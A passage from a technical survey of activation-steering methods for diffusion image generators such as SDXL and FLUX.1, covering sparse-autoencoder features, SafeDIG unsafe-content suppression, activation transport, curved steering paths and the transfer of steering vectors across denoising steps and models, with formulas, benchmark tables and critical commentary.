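$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij} f_\rho .$$

A user can add a tiger's stripes to one part of a picture by setting the numbers $A_{ij}$ to zero everywhere else. The numbers can also be proportional to the feature's coefficient at each position. Setting $A_{ij}=-s_\rho$ removes the contribution that the encoder attributes to the feature and leaves positions without the feature unchanged, which is also the goal of CASteer's clipping rule.

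In SDXL, adding the tiger-texture feature to both guidance passes had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked when it was added only to the pass with the prompt. The best results came from adding the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other. This fits the earlier calculation for a guidance scale of 4.5, where a change to the prompted pass alone has 4.5 times the effect of the same change to both passes, and opposite changes to the two passes have eight times the effect.

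### What the features can and cannot do

The autoencoder learns features without concept labels, so the features have to be labelled afterwards. For the block in the shrinking half, GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", based on the images that activated it most. Surkov and colleagues then generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts.

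This is good evidence that the features respond to particular content, but failing to respond in 40% of the images would be a serious problem for erasure, because subtracting a feature in proportion to its coefficient does nothing when the coefficient is zero. Some of the misses may come from inaccurate captions or from the model not following the prompt.

To measure steering, Surkov and colleagues used 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes. They generated both images from the same noise, located the animals with a segmentation model and transferred sparse features from the pig's region to the bunny's. For comparison, they also transferred individual neurons or the entire activation. For the same amount of change to the original image, measured by LPIPS, the sparse features brought the result closer to the new prompt in eight of nine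 kinds of edit.

The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. This is a concern for concept erasure, because local subtraction may move a subject without removing it.

Transferring the entire activation was also very effective, and transferring more features approaches the same result, apart from the reconstruction error. In this test, the dictionary's advantage was a smaller, more selective transfer. The test does not show that a sparse feature beats an averaged steering vector, because both comparison methods copied activations between two specific images.

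Changes to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from one block in the expanding half, and changes to objects and poses relied more on the other. Features from the bottleneck had little effect. In the class-steering results of *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, the bottleneck was also a poorer site than the blocks around it.

### Sparse features in FLUX.1

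Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on FLUX.1 [schnell], using block 18's update to the image stream. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* later used the same site for similar reasons. The autoencoder learned 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time, from a random 10% of the image tokens for each of a million prompts.

The steering method adds a feature to the output of every block from 18 onwards. The example images show the intended changes in both FLUX.1 [schnell] and FLUX.1 [dev], but there are no measurements for either model. The procedure clearly carries over to a joint-attention transformer, but the claim that it works equally well there is untested.

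Block 18 can be a reasonable choice for the dictionary even though SHIFT's vectors did very little in blocks 12 to 18, because SHIFT steers the text stream and the dictionary describes the image stream. *DifFRACT* suggests that most of the prompt's content has already reached the image tokens by this depth. If so, a late block can be a good site in the image stream even when it is a poor one in the text stream.

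For cross-attention transformers, *D-Scope* uses the same kind of dictionary to steer SANA.

### SafeDIG and the transfer to new kinds of unsafe content

At ICML 2025, Cywiński and Deja presented SAeUron, which uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from U-Net models. Surkov and colleagues rank features with a similar score, which is each feature's share of all feature activity on images with the concept minus its share on images without it. Features with high scores are active because of the concept, not just active in general. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders for erasure.

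*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeDIG, a method for joint-attention transformers. It aims to choose a steering site without training an autoencoder for every layer, and to extend protection to a kind of content with few examples.

SafeDIG starts from paired safe and harmful prompts. At each candidate site $\ell$, it records the difference $a = a^{+} - a^{-}$ between the safe and the harmful activation. The candidates include the text encoder, the double-stream blocks and the single-stream blocks. Before training any autoencoder, SafeDIG gives each combination of a site and a steering rule $o$ a score:

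$$R(\ell,o) = \alpha S_{\mathrm{sem}} + \rho S_{\mathrm{bind}} + \eta S_{\mathrm{stab}} - \xi C .$$

The semantic term $S_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the average cosine between the differences and the text embedding of the harmful category. The binding term $S_{\mathrm{bind}}$ is the average cosine between the differences and a summary of the image tokens. The stability term $S_{\mathrm{stab}}$ is high when the rule would make similar changes across examples and denoising steps. $C$ combines running time, activation size and the size of the change. The weights are non-negative and add up to one.

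This takes much less work than training and testing an autoencoder everywhere, but it relies on comparing vectors from different spaces. A fixed projection brings the activations to the same length as a text embedding, but the cosine between them is not guaranteed to measure shared meaning as it does between two CLIP vectors. Xue and colleagues report that the double-stream blocks often give the best balance between protecting against new content and keeping the existing protection, and describe the single-stream blocks as powerful but more sensitive to a change of subject.

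At the chosen site, the autoencoder learns from the differences with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a-D(E(a))\|^2 + \lambda\|E(a)\|_1 ,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The sum of absolute coefficients takes the place of the count in the earlier formula and has a usable gradient. For a new kind of harmful content, SafeDIG keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the decoder on a few examples. The same features thus stay available, but the directions they stand for can adjust.

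During generation, the method applies one of two rules. With $\hat a$ for the full reconstruction and $\hat a_{\mathrm{harm}}$ for a reconstruction from harmful features alone, they are

$$\text{Blend: } a' = (1-\beta)a+\beta \hat a, \qquad \text{Repel: } a' = a-\gamma(\hat a_{\mathrm{harm}}-a).$$

Repel can be rearranged as $a'=(1+\gamma)a-\gamma\hat a_{\mathrm{harm}}$. If the harmful features reconstruct the harmful part of the activation exactly, Repel leaves that part unchanged and amplifies the rest, rather than subtracting the harmful part. For example, with $\gamma=0.5$, an activation with 2 units along a harmful direction and 4 along a harmless one ends up with 2 and 6. A later normalisation layer would turn this into a relative reduction, which may be why the rule works. SafeDIG also limits the size of the change to protect image quality.

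The equations use the same symbol for the training differences and for the activation at generation time. A user's prompt has no safe counterpart to subtract, so the autoencoder may receive inputs quite different from its training data.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on I2P. They used six of its seven categories for the original training data and the seventh, sexual content, as the new category. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The table gives the share of unsafe images, followed by the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image.

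| Model and method | Sexual: images | Sexual: prompts | All: images | All: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], unmodified | 16.5% | 44.6% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| SAeUron, adapted | 14.9% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| SafeDIG | 8.0% | 30.3% | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unmodified | 29.6% | 68.0% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| SAeUron, adapted | 26.1% | 75.8% | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| SafeDIG | 16.2% | 44.7% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

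On both models, SafeDIG reduced unsafe images in the new category by about the same proportion as overall, roughly half on FLUX.1 and 45% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The adaptation therefore seems to work, although the decoder had seen some sexual content and the test did not cover a category with no examples. Konovalova and colleagues found that steering vectors for most I2P categories point in nearly the same direction, which makes the transfer less surprising.

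Per-prompt figures matter when users can retry a prompt. On FLUX.1, 30% of sexual prompts still produced at least one unsafe image out of ten.

SAeUron reduced the share of unsafe images but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. Both can happen if the remaining unsafe images are spread over more prompts. SAeUron is a U-Net method that Xue and colleagues adapted as a baseline, so its weak result is poor evidence of how well a version designed for transformers would do.

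### Moving a whole distribution of activations

Adding an averaged difference to a set of activations shifts their centre without changing their spread. Activation transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, can also change the spread. It fits a separate function for each channel of a layer to turn the values seen with one kind of prompt into those seen with another.

In one dimension, the cheapest such function matches ranks: it sends the lowest value to the lowest, the median to the median, and so on. Storing a full function for every channel would take too much memory, so Rodríguez and colleagues use a straight-line approximation, $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$. They sort the source values $a_{(i)}$ and the target values $b_{(i)}$ and fit the line by least squares:

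$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)(b_{(i)}-\bar b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-\bar a)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a .$$

Suppose a channel takes the values 4, 2 and 6 for ordinary prompts and 7, 5 and 6 for the same prompts in a watercolour style. Sorted, the two sets are (2, 4, 6) and (5, 6, 7), with means of 4 and 6. The numerator of $\omega$ is $(-2)(-1)+0+(2)(1)=4$ and the denominator is $4+0+4=8$, so $\omega=0.5$ and $\beta=4$.

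| Original value | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by the difference of means | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Affine map | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The shift gets the centre right but produces values of 4 and 8, which never occurred with the watercolour prompts. The affine map reproduces the target values. The paper's printed formula divides by the spread of the target values instead, so reimplementing it as printed would give a slope of 2 and outputs of 2, 6 and 10 in this example.

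The strength $\lambda$ has a fixed meaning, unlike a multiplier on a vector:

$$T_\lambda(a)=(1-\lambda)a+\lambda T(a).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the activation doesn't change, and at $\lambda=1$ it moves the full distance. In the example, $\lambda=0.5$ turns 2 into 3.5. The line depends only on the sorted values, so the two sets of prompts don't have to form contrastive pairs. After fitting the map, developers can merge it into neighbouring linear layers, so it adds no computation.

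To remove a concept, the method changes only values within the range observed on prompts with the concept. This could help at sites where CASteer's projection fails. In the earlier example, where values are about 12 with Snoopy and 10 without him, a fitted map would change 12 to 10 and, if the two ranges do not overlap, leave 10 unchanged.

### Activation transport on SDXL and FLUX.1

Rodríguez and colleagues applied the same method to both backbones. They changed the outputs of all normalisation layers in the U-Net of a distilled, four-step SDXL, and the outputs of most residual layers in FLUX.1 [schnell].

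The maps for styles such as anime, cyberpunk and watercolour were fitted on 2,048 captions with and without added style words, then tested on 512 others. With the maps applied at full strength in SDXL, the share of images that CLIP classified as the intended style rose from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept roughly 80% of their similarity to the original caption.

On both models, the style was strongest at $\lambda=1$. The comparison method, which adds a vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary, worked best at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.1. A shared scale makes it easier to move to a new architecture. SHIFT, by contrast, needs strengths on a different scale at each site.

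Rodríguez and colleagues also tested removal with prompts that mention something only to exclude it, such as a plate of food from which "a pink elephant is missing". Image generators often draw the elephant anyway. Maps fitted for pink elephants, white bears and gorillas suppressed them on both models and preserved the rest of the picture better than the comparison method. This is a harder test than adding a style, because the prompt supplies the concept's name throughout generation.

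The main limitation is that the fitted map treats each channel separately. Suppose two channels have values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for one kind of prompt, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for another. Each channel takes the values 1 and −1 in both cases, so the map changes nothing. The difference in averages would also be zero. A dictionary of features or a trained vector could still provide a useful direction.

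LinEAS (NeurIPS 2025), the successor to activation transport, replaces layer-by-layer fitting with end-to-end training, using a loss that compares distributions of activations. The maps for different layers can then adapt to one another, which addresses the same double-counting of changes that affects SHIFT.

### A trained control for style

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, train a small network to steer a frozen U-Net towards a style. The method averages the CLIP text encoder's token vectors for the prompt, and a two-layer network turns this average into a short code $v$. This code is the bottleneck in what they call a bottlenecked interface, and has nothing to do with the bottleneck of the U-Net. Each steered block then computes its own scale $\gamma_\ell$ and shift $\beta_\ell$ from the shared code, and the method adds

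$$\Delta_\ell = s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma_\ell(v)\odot \mathrm{GN}(h_\ell)+\beta_\ell(v)\big)$$

to the block's activations. $\mathrm{GN}$ is group normalisation, which standardises channels in groups and is common in U-Nets. The factor $f(t)$ keeps the change small in the early denoising steps and lets it grow towards the end, when texture and colour are still easy to alter. The user sets the strength $s$ for each image, and at $s=0$ the model behaves exactly as before.

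Wu and Summa train the network with the ordinary denoising loss on paintings in the target style. Their method therefore needs example images, whereas CASteer and SHIFT need only prompts. They attach the network to the middle and expanding blocks of the U-Net, though four other placements gave similar results. A code of 16 numbers worked as well as longer ones.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared the method with a LoRA of similar size trained on the same Art Nouveau images. They measured style by how much closer an image moved to the average CLIP vector of real examples, and content by the image's CLIP similarity to the unsteered version.

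| Content similarity, steering / LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

Steering gave more style for about the same content, although the last row slightly favours steering because it also changed the content more there. Increasing the LoRA's strength eventually weakened the style while still damaging the image. Steering showed no such reversal in any of the four styles tested. A single fixed direction, extracted from the trained changes, achieved about 69% of the style shift at the same content similarity, so most of the effect does not depend on adapting the change to the prompt.

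The method also works on SDXL but preserves less of the content. At $s=1$, the Art Nouveau shift was 0.024 on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, but content similarity was 0.828 on SDXL, compared with 0.931 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Wu and Summa tested only U-Nets. The formula is similar to the modulation in transformers, which also scales and shifts normalised activations. A version for FLUX.1 could therefore replace group normalisation with layer normalisation. It would need a new choice of blocks, since transformers lack the U-Net's expanding half, and there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

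### When the path between two attributes is curved

Adding more and more of one vector moves an activation along a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* questions whether the degrees of an attribute lie on such a line. The researchers chose ten attributes with a natural order and wrote five prompts for each. Hair, for example, ran from "straight" through "slightly wavy", "wavy" and "curly" to "coily". They generated the five images for each attribute from the same noise and compared the updates of block 18 in FLUX.1.

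If the attribute followed a straight line, the average activations for the three middle prompts would lie on the line between those for the two end prompts. The researchers measured how much of the move from the first prompt to each of the others was perpendicular to that line, on a scale from zero (along the line) to one (entirely perpendicular). The values for the middle prompts all exceeded 0.4 and were usually above 0.7.

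The researchers take 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the move is along the line. That is correct if the measure compares squared lengths. If it compares lengths, as the name "residual norm" suggests, the part along the line still has 71% of the full length, by Pythagoras.

The activations for any set of prompts would probably also deviate somewhat from a straight line, because each activation has 3,072 entries and every new word brings its own associations. A chrysalis is not a visual mixture of a caterpillar and a butterfly, so its activation would have to contain something that neither of theirs has. The measurement shows that a straight line misses the activations for the middle prompts, but whether this matters for steering depends on the images.

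The proposed method, KANSteer, learns an encoder $e$ that gives every activation a position $z$ on a scale, and a curve $\gamma(z)$ through activation space. For two prompts $i<j$ with activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the same seed and image position, the curve should reproduce the difference:

$$L=\sum_{i<j}\big\|\gamma(e(x_j))-\gamma(e(x_i))-(x_j-x_i)\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\,e(x_i)-e(x_j)\big).$$

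The second sum penalises positions in the wrong order. Both parts are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build functions out of adjustable one-dimensional curves, so each channel of $\gamma$ has its own curve. To steer by an amount $\alpha$, the method adds

$$\nu_\alpha(x)=\gamma(e(x)+\alpha)-\gamma(e(x)).$$

On the curve $\gamma(z)=(z,z^2)$, increasing $z$ from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), while increasing it from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3). The vector to add therefore depends on how far the attribute has already developed.

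### What the curve gains

The researchers fitted the curve and a linear direction on one-step images from schnell. They used separate images to choose the best strength for each degree of an attribute, then tested on new seeds. Directional CLIP measures whether the image changed in the direction the prompts describe. FID compares the steered images with images made directly from the corresponding prompts. The last column gives the share of the differences between activations that the fit doesn't explain.

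| Model | Directional CLIP, linear / curve | FID, linear / curve | Unexplained, linear / curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], 1 step | 0.108 / 0.170 | 47.9 / 28.6 | 62% / 47% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], 4 steps | 0.086 / 0.149 | 38.2 / 28.3 | 49% / 45% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.053 / 0.110 | 46.7 / 33.8 | 54% / 48% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], fitted on three of five degrees | 0.050 / 0.110 | 89.1 / 61.7 | 69% / 55% |

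The curve did better than linear steering throughout. In the example images, linear steering often leaves hair straight and then suddenly makes it curly, while the curve passes through wavy hair. The last row is the hardest test, because the method learned only from straight to wavy hair and had to extend the change to curly and coily hair.

These are averages over ten attributes, but on one-step schnell the linear direction scored higher on directional CLIP for summer and autumn. Both methods had little effect on the butterfly, with scores of 0.012 and 0.108 for the final stage.

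It is less clear how much of the gain comes from curvature. For hair, the changes predicted by the learned curve had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the linear direction. But a straight line captures about 75% of the variation along that curve, and more for other attributes, so a line fitted to the curve should do much better than 0.20. Part of the gain may come from finding a better direction.

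The comparison also covers less of the earlier work than the paper suggests. The paper describes activation transport and CASteer as adding a fixed vector, but both make changes that depend on the current activation. Neither was tested, so the results do not show that a curved path is better than an affine map or a projection. This matters mainly for gradual control, since removing a concept such as Snoopy does not require convincing intermediate states.

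### Which methods depend on a particular layer

| Method | Where it acts | U-Nets tested | Transformers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features of Surkov and colleagues | updates of whole blocks | SDXL Turbo, SDXL | FLUX.1 [schnell] and [dev], examples only |
| SafeDIG | text encoder or transformer blocks | none | FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Activation transport | normalisation layers in the U-Net, residual layers in the transformer | distilled SDXL | FLUX.1 [schnell] |
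| SteeringDiffusion | normalised activations in middle and expanding blocks | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | none |
| KANSteer | image-stream updates from block 18 onwards | none | FLUX.1 [schnell] and [dev] |

None of these methods needs the output of a cross-attention layer. The SDXL blocks that Surkov and colleagues used contain such layers, but their method needs only the block's update and also runs on FLUX.1. Activation transport has the strongest evidence of working across backbones, because Rodríguez and colleagues measured the same styles and concepts on both backbones.

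SteeringDiffusion is the only method in the table that depends on a specific type of layer, and this applies only to its current form, which uses group normalisation and the expanding half of a U-Net. SafeDIG's candidate sites follow the layout of joint-attention transformers, but its autoencoder could be trained on any layer whose activations differ between safe and harmful prompts. KANSteer needs only activations for several degrees of an attribute, which a U-Net can also provide.

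Each method learns a dictionary, map or curve that is specific to one layer. A feature has 1,280 entries in SDXL and 3,072 in FLUX.1, so using the method on a different architecture requires collecting new activations and refitting.

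## Reusing a steering vector across denoising steps and across models

Papers on steering use the word "transfer" for four different things:

- applying a vector from one denoising step at the other steps of the same model
- applying it in a close relative of the model, such as its distilled version
- applying it in a model with a different architecture
- repeating the method on a new model with newly computed vectors

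Claims that a steering method works beyond U-Nets nearly always concern newly computed vectors. Gaintseva and colleagues steered SANA with vectors from SANA-Sprint, not from a U-Net. Konovalova and colleagues write that SHIFT "transfers across MM-DiT architectures" because it also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which needs its own vectors. They use the same word for applying vectors computed on FLUX.1 [schnell] unchanged to FLUX.1 [dev].

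### One vector for every step

SHIFT computes its vectors at the first denoising step and applies them at all later ones. Konovalova and colleagues tested this shortcut by erasing Snoopy from schnell, whose four steps they number 0 to 3.

| Vectors in the transformer | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| none, only the pooled text embedding steered | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| first-step vectors at steps 0 and 1 | 18.8 | 51.4 |
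| first-step vectors at steps 2 and 3 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| first-step vectors at all steps | 18.7 | 51.7 |
| separate vectors for each step | 18.7 | 51.6 |

The unmodified model scores 28.0 for Snoopy. The first-step vectors erased Snoopy as well as separate vectors for each step did, and nearly all of their effect came from steps 0 and 1. They seem to have had no effect at steps 2 and 3, because the results match those of steering only the pooled text embedding. The first row comes from a different ablation, but the settings appear to be the same, since both ablations report the same values for steering at all steps.

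Side effects arise at the same steps as the erasure. Pictures of Mickey Mouse changed as much when the vectors acted only at steps 0 and 1 as when they acted at every step. Skipping the late steps therefore saves a little computation but does not reduce the changes to other subjects.

Computing vectors at only one step saves more time on slower models. On an A100 graphics card, the first step of dev takes 0.57 seconds per prompt, while all 28 steps take 13.33 seconds. The 270 prompts in the nudity set would therefore take less than three minutes instead of an hour. One set of vectors takes 57 MB, so storing a separate set for each of dev's 28 steps would take about 1.6 GB.

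Konovalova and colleagues call this "temporal invariance", which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. They compared the averaged differences at step 0 with those at later steps. The cosine similarity was generally high at step 1 but fell to its lowest value at step 2 or 3 for every concept. Even at step 1, it was as low as 0.26. At that value, each unit of steering strength moves an activation 0.26 units along the right direction and 0.97 units perpendicular to it.

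So the direction does change, but mostly at steps where text-stream steering no longer matters. Some of the change may come from the images. The two runs of a prompt pair start from the same noise, but their latents differ at later steps, and joint attention carries that difference into the text stream.

The comparison with vectors computed separately for each step covers only one concept in a four-step model. Strong erasure on dev shows that first-step vectors remain useful over 28 steps, but not that they match per-step vectors.

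### Why late steps have so little effect

*DifFRACT* offers an explanation based on circuit tracing, which identifies the earlier computations that determine a particular feature. In the first 16 double-stream blocks of schnell, it replaces each stream's feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wide network that predicts the feed-forward network's output as a sum of a few learned features. It then fixes the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values from one run.

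With these values fixed, the input $h^*$ to a chosen feature is a sum of separate contributions:

$$h^* = b + \sum_s A_s, \qquad A_s = z_s\,(g_s \odot r_s)^\top f_s .$$

The second formula applies when source $s$ is an earlier feature with activation $z_s$, which adds the direction $f_s$ to its stream. The modulation gate $r_s$ rescales that direction, and the gradient $g_s$ measures how strongly a change in that stream affects $h^*$. The remaining sources are the starting embeddings and the transcoders' errors. The constant $b$ contains all terms that do not depend on the input.

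The researchers traced 20 image-stream features at each of schnell's four steps, which gave 80 contribution graphs. The text share is the sum of the absolute contributions from text-stream sources divided by the sum from both streams. They repeated the analysis on two other models at matching noise levels.

| Model | Text share, first to last step | Connections between streams, first to last step |
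|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 89.9% to 5.4% | 14.9% to 2.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 77.9% to 6.1% | 10.7% to 2.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5% to 36.1% | 21.5% to 12.4% |

At the first step, the image tokens contain only noise, so most of the useful information has to come from the text. Later, the image tokens hold a partly formed picture and rely mainly on one another. SHIFT's transformer vectors change only the text stream, so they lose their influence as the image tokens stop using it.

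An intervention supports this account. Suppressing the text-stream features for "cat" at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, but suppressing them at steps 2 and 3 never removed it.

The 5.4% comes from graphs that each explain one feature in the first 16 blocks and leave out the single-stream blocks, so it doesn't measure the text's share of the finished picture. For image-stream features, errors account for 30% of the input to be explained, compared with 46% for learned features. Konovalova and Alanov worked on both papers, so the two aren't fully independent. However, other researchers found something similar in Qwen-Image, where switching off the heads that attend most to the prompt's words during the last 80% of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

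The text share falls much less in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so steering the text stream late may have more effect there than in FLUX.1. An experiment like the one on schnell could test this.

Whether early steps work best also depends on where a method intervenes and on the noise level at which it computes its vectors. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, which computes its direction from images with little noise, got better results on a U-Net by steering in the second half of the steps.

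### Distilled and undistilled versions of a model

A distilled model usually has the same layers as the original and starts training from its weights. A steering vector from one therefore has the right length for the other, and each entry is likely to have a similar role in both.

Gaintseva and colleagues reduce the computation CASteer needs by computing vectors in a single step of SDXL Turbo and applying them in SDXL, which they run for 30 steps. This transfers the vectors both to another model and to other denoising steps. NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 282 to 27 without clipping and 26 with it. The same procedure worked from SANA-Sprint to SANA, so the transfer does not require a U-Net.

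These results show that the transferred vectors work, but not how they compare with vectors from SDXL or SANA itself. Gaintseva and colleagues also tried single-step vectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied version 1.4's vectors to version 1.5, which has the same architecture.

Using the same vector at every step has another advantage. In SDXL and SANA, the last operation in a cross-attention layer is multiplication by an output matrix $W$. Developers can therefore build the steering rule without clipping into the weights:

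$$c' = (I-\beta s s^\top)\,Wz = W'z, \qquad W'=(I-\beta s s^\top)\,W .$$

The steered model then runs as fast as the original. Using a different vector at each step would require changing the weights during generation. The clipped rule cannot be built into the weights because it depends on the sign of each token's component along $s$.

Konovalova and colleagues steered dev both with its own vectors and with vectors from schnell, a comparison that is missing for SDXL.

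| Erased from FLUX.1 [dev] | Unmodified | Vectors from dev | Vectors from schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, NudeNet detections, with gate | 605 | 152 | 156 |
| Nudity, no gate | 605 | 79 | 83 |
| Nudity, steering attention outputs | 605 | 215 | 152 |
| Snoopy, CLIP score, no gate | 27.43 | 16.42 | 17.01 |
| Van Gogh, images judged to be in his style | 68% | 10% | 20% |
| McKernan, images judged to be in the style | 88% | 32% | 32% |

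The count of 152 appears twice, but the two results have different breakdowns by body part, so they probably come from different runs.

When SHIFT steers block outputs, vectors from schnell work almost as well as dev's own for nudity and Snoopy. Without the gate, schnell's vectors gave slightly better images for ordinary captions, with an FID of 37.0 against 37.3 and a CLIP score of 30.00 against 29.70. For Van Gogh, schnell's vectors left twice as many images in his style as dev's did, though the test was small.

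When SHIFT steers dev's attention outputs, schnell's vectors remove more nudity than dev's own. This could be because schnell gives cleaner averaged differences, or because its vectors have a larger effect at the same nominal strength. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Konovalova and colleagues also say that transferred vectors perform about as well as native ones when SHIFT removes all seven I2P categories, but their table for dev contains results only for the transferred vectors.

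For nudity, the vectors from schnell and dev have an average cosine of 0.709 across the 19 blocks, with a minimum of 0.537. Some of this similarity is not specific to nudity, since the cosine with a different concept's vector is 0.251. At a cosine of 0.709, the part of schnell's vector perpendicular to dev's is about as long as the part along it. The two sets of vectors still erase nudity almost equally well, so vectors can have similar effects without being nearly parallel.

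### Translating vectors between networks

A steering vector from one model may be meaningless in another, even when their layers have the same width. Shuffling a network's channels and rearranging all its weights to match leaves its images exactly the same, but a steering vector from before the shuffle then acts on the wrong channels. Nothing in separate training makes two models arrange their channels in the same way.

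A steering vector from one model can't be added to another model's activations if the two models have different widths, as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium do.

A learned map could solve both problems. One would run two models on the same inputs, record the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, and train a function to predict $h_B$ from $h_A$. If the function is affine, $M(h)=Bh+d$, it turns a contrastive difference into

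$$M(h^+)-M(h^-)=B(h^+-h^-).$$

The constant $d$ cancels, so multiplying the steering vector by $B$ translates it. With a non-linear map, the translated difference also depends on the activations, so one vector in the first model can correspond to many changes in the second.

Prakash and colleagues include such maps in their toolkit, DreamReader. They adapt the idea from language models, where researchers have transferred interventions between models. DreamReader can fit affine maps and small non-linear networks, including maps between layers of different sizes.

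In their test, they trained a non-linear map from the middle block of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned with a LoRA to the same block of the base model. They computed a direction from two prompts, such as "a photo of a Black man" and "a photo of a man", translated it with the map, and added the result to the base model's activations. Example images show a man before and after steering towards "Black", and a child before and after steering towards "sad".

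Both networks are the same U-Net with slightly different weights, so this experiment does not show transfer between architectures. It also does not test adding the fine-tuned model's vector to the base model without translating it. Vectors from SDXL Turbo work in SDXL unchanged, so the untranslated vector might have worked just as well here. Neither of the two examples includes measurements of success or image quality.

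Prakash and colleagues leave support for FLUX-style models to future work. A test of reusing a steering vector between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 would also have to match noise levels and image positions, because the two models divide the image differently and use different latents.

### Vectors shared between text and image generation

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) study transfer between text and image generation within the same model. They test UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate images by predicting one token after another, as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. Each model uses the same weights for text and image tokens.

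For each of eight concepts, such as emotion, age and colour, Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of sentences and made 100 pairs of edited images. They averaged the differences in activations between pair members to get one vector from text and one from images, then added each vector to text tokens and to image tokens. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the intended end of the scale. Recovery is the transferred vector's average success across a range of strengths, divided by the average success of the vector made from the same kind of data as the tokens being steered.

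Averaged across concepts, models and layer ranges, recovery was 104% when vectors from text were applied to images and 68% when vectors from images were applied to text. Emotion vectors had 95% recovery both ways. The left-to-right vector almost completely failed to transfer, with 8% recovery on images and 1% on text.

A recovery above 100% can mean that the comparison vector is weak. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors averaged 110% and 120% recovery on images, but vectors computed from images steered images only about half as well in these models as in UniAR. Each vector also had its own range of strengths, so the percentages don't compare equal interventions.

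Some vectors changed images in unexpected ways. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector from formal and colloquial versions of the same sentences, none of which mentioned clothes or rooms. When they added it to UniAR's image tokens, people appeared in more formal clothing and the pictures took on a more luxurious, minimalist style.

Text and image activations still lie far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the gap between happy images and happy sentences is, on average, over ten times as large as the gap between happy and sad images. However, the sad-to-happy directions in text and images have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so a concept can change both sets of activations in partly similar ways.

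This transfer happens within one model, so it does not show that a vector can move between U-Nets and diffusion transformers. It suggests an experiment for FLUX.1, whose 38 single-stream blocks also apply the same weights to text and image tokens. A vector computed from text tokens in those blocks might work on image tokens. There is less reason to expect this in the double-stream blocks, where each stream has its own weights.

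Zeng and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wang and Li (2026) of BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating text and images. BAGEL generates images with a flow model, which makes it more similar to FLUX.1. Wang and Li found that vectors derived from text could steer its images, but they did not find comparable transfer from images to text.

### Repeating the method on a new model

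Repeating a method on another model with new vectors avoids having to match the two models' activations, but the settings may still need to change. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Konovalova and colleagues use a strength of 50 and cap the cosine gate at 0.3, compared with 250 and 0.15 in their strongest setting for schnell. The maximum strength before the classifier acts is therefore 15, compared with 37.5 for schnell. Activations in the two models may typically differ in size, so these numbers do not show which model is steered more strongly.

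CASteer's steering strength is easier to transfer between models. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$ for erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and SANA. The change is proportional to each token's component along the steering vector, so it scales with the model's activations.

*DifFRACT* shows that a method can carry over while its side effects grow. Image generators often draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. To correct such errors in schnell, the researchers suppressed an image-stream feature for red and three text-stream features chosen from a graph of what contributed to it. Over eight prompts with 30 seeds each, this raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36.2% to 82.1%, while suppressing the red feature alone raised it to only 56.2%. But with all four features suppressed, 13.8% of the images no longer showed a recognisable object.

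For dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the researchers trained new transcoders and chose new features. They then looked only at images where the unmodified model had drawn the usual colour instead of the requested one.

| Model and choice of additional features | Colour corrected | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], from the graph | 81.9% | 7.2% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], active together with red | 62.7% | 31.3% |
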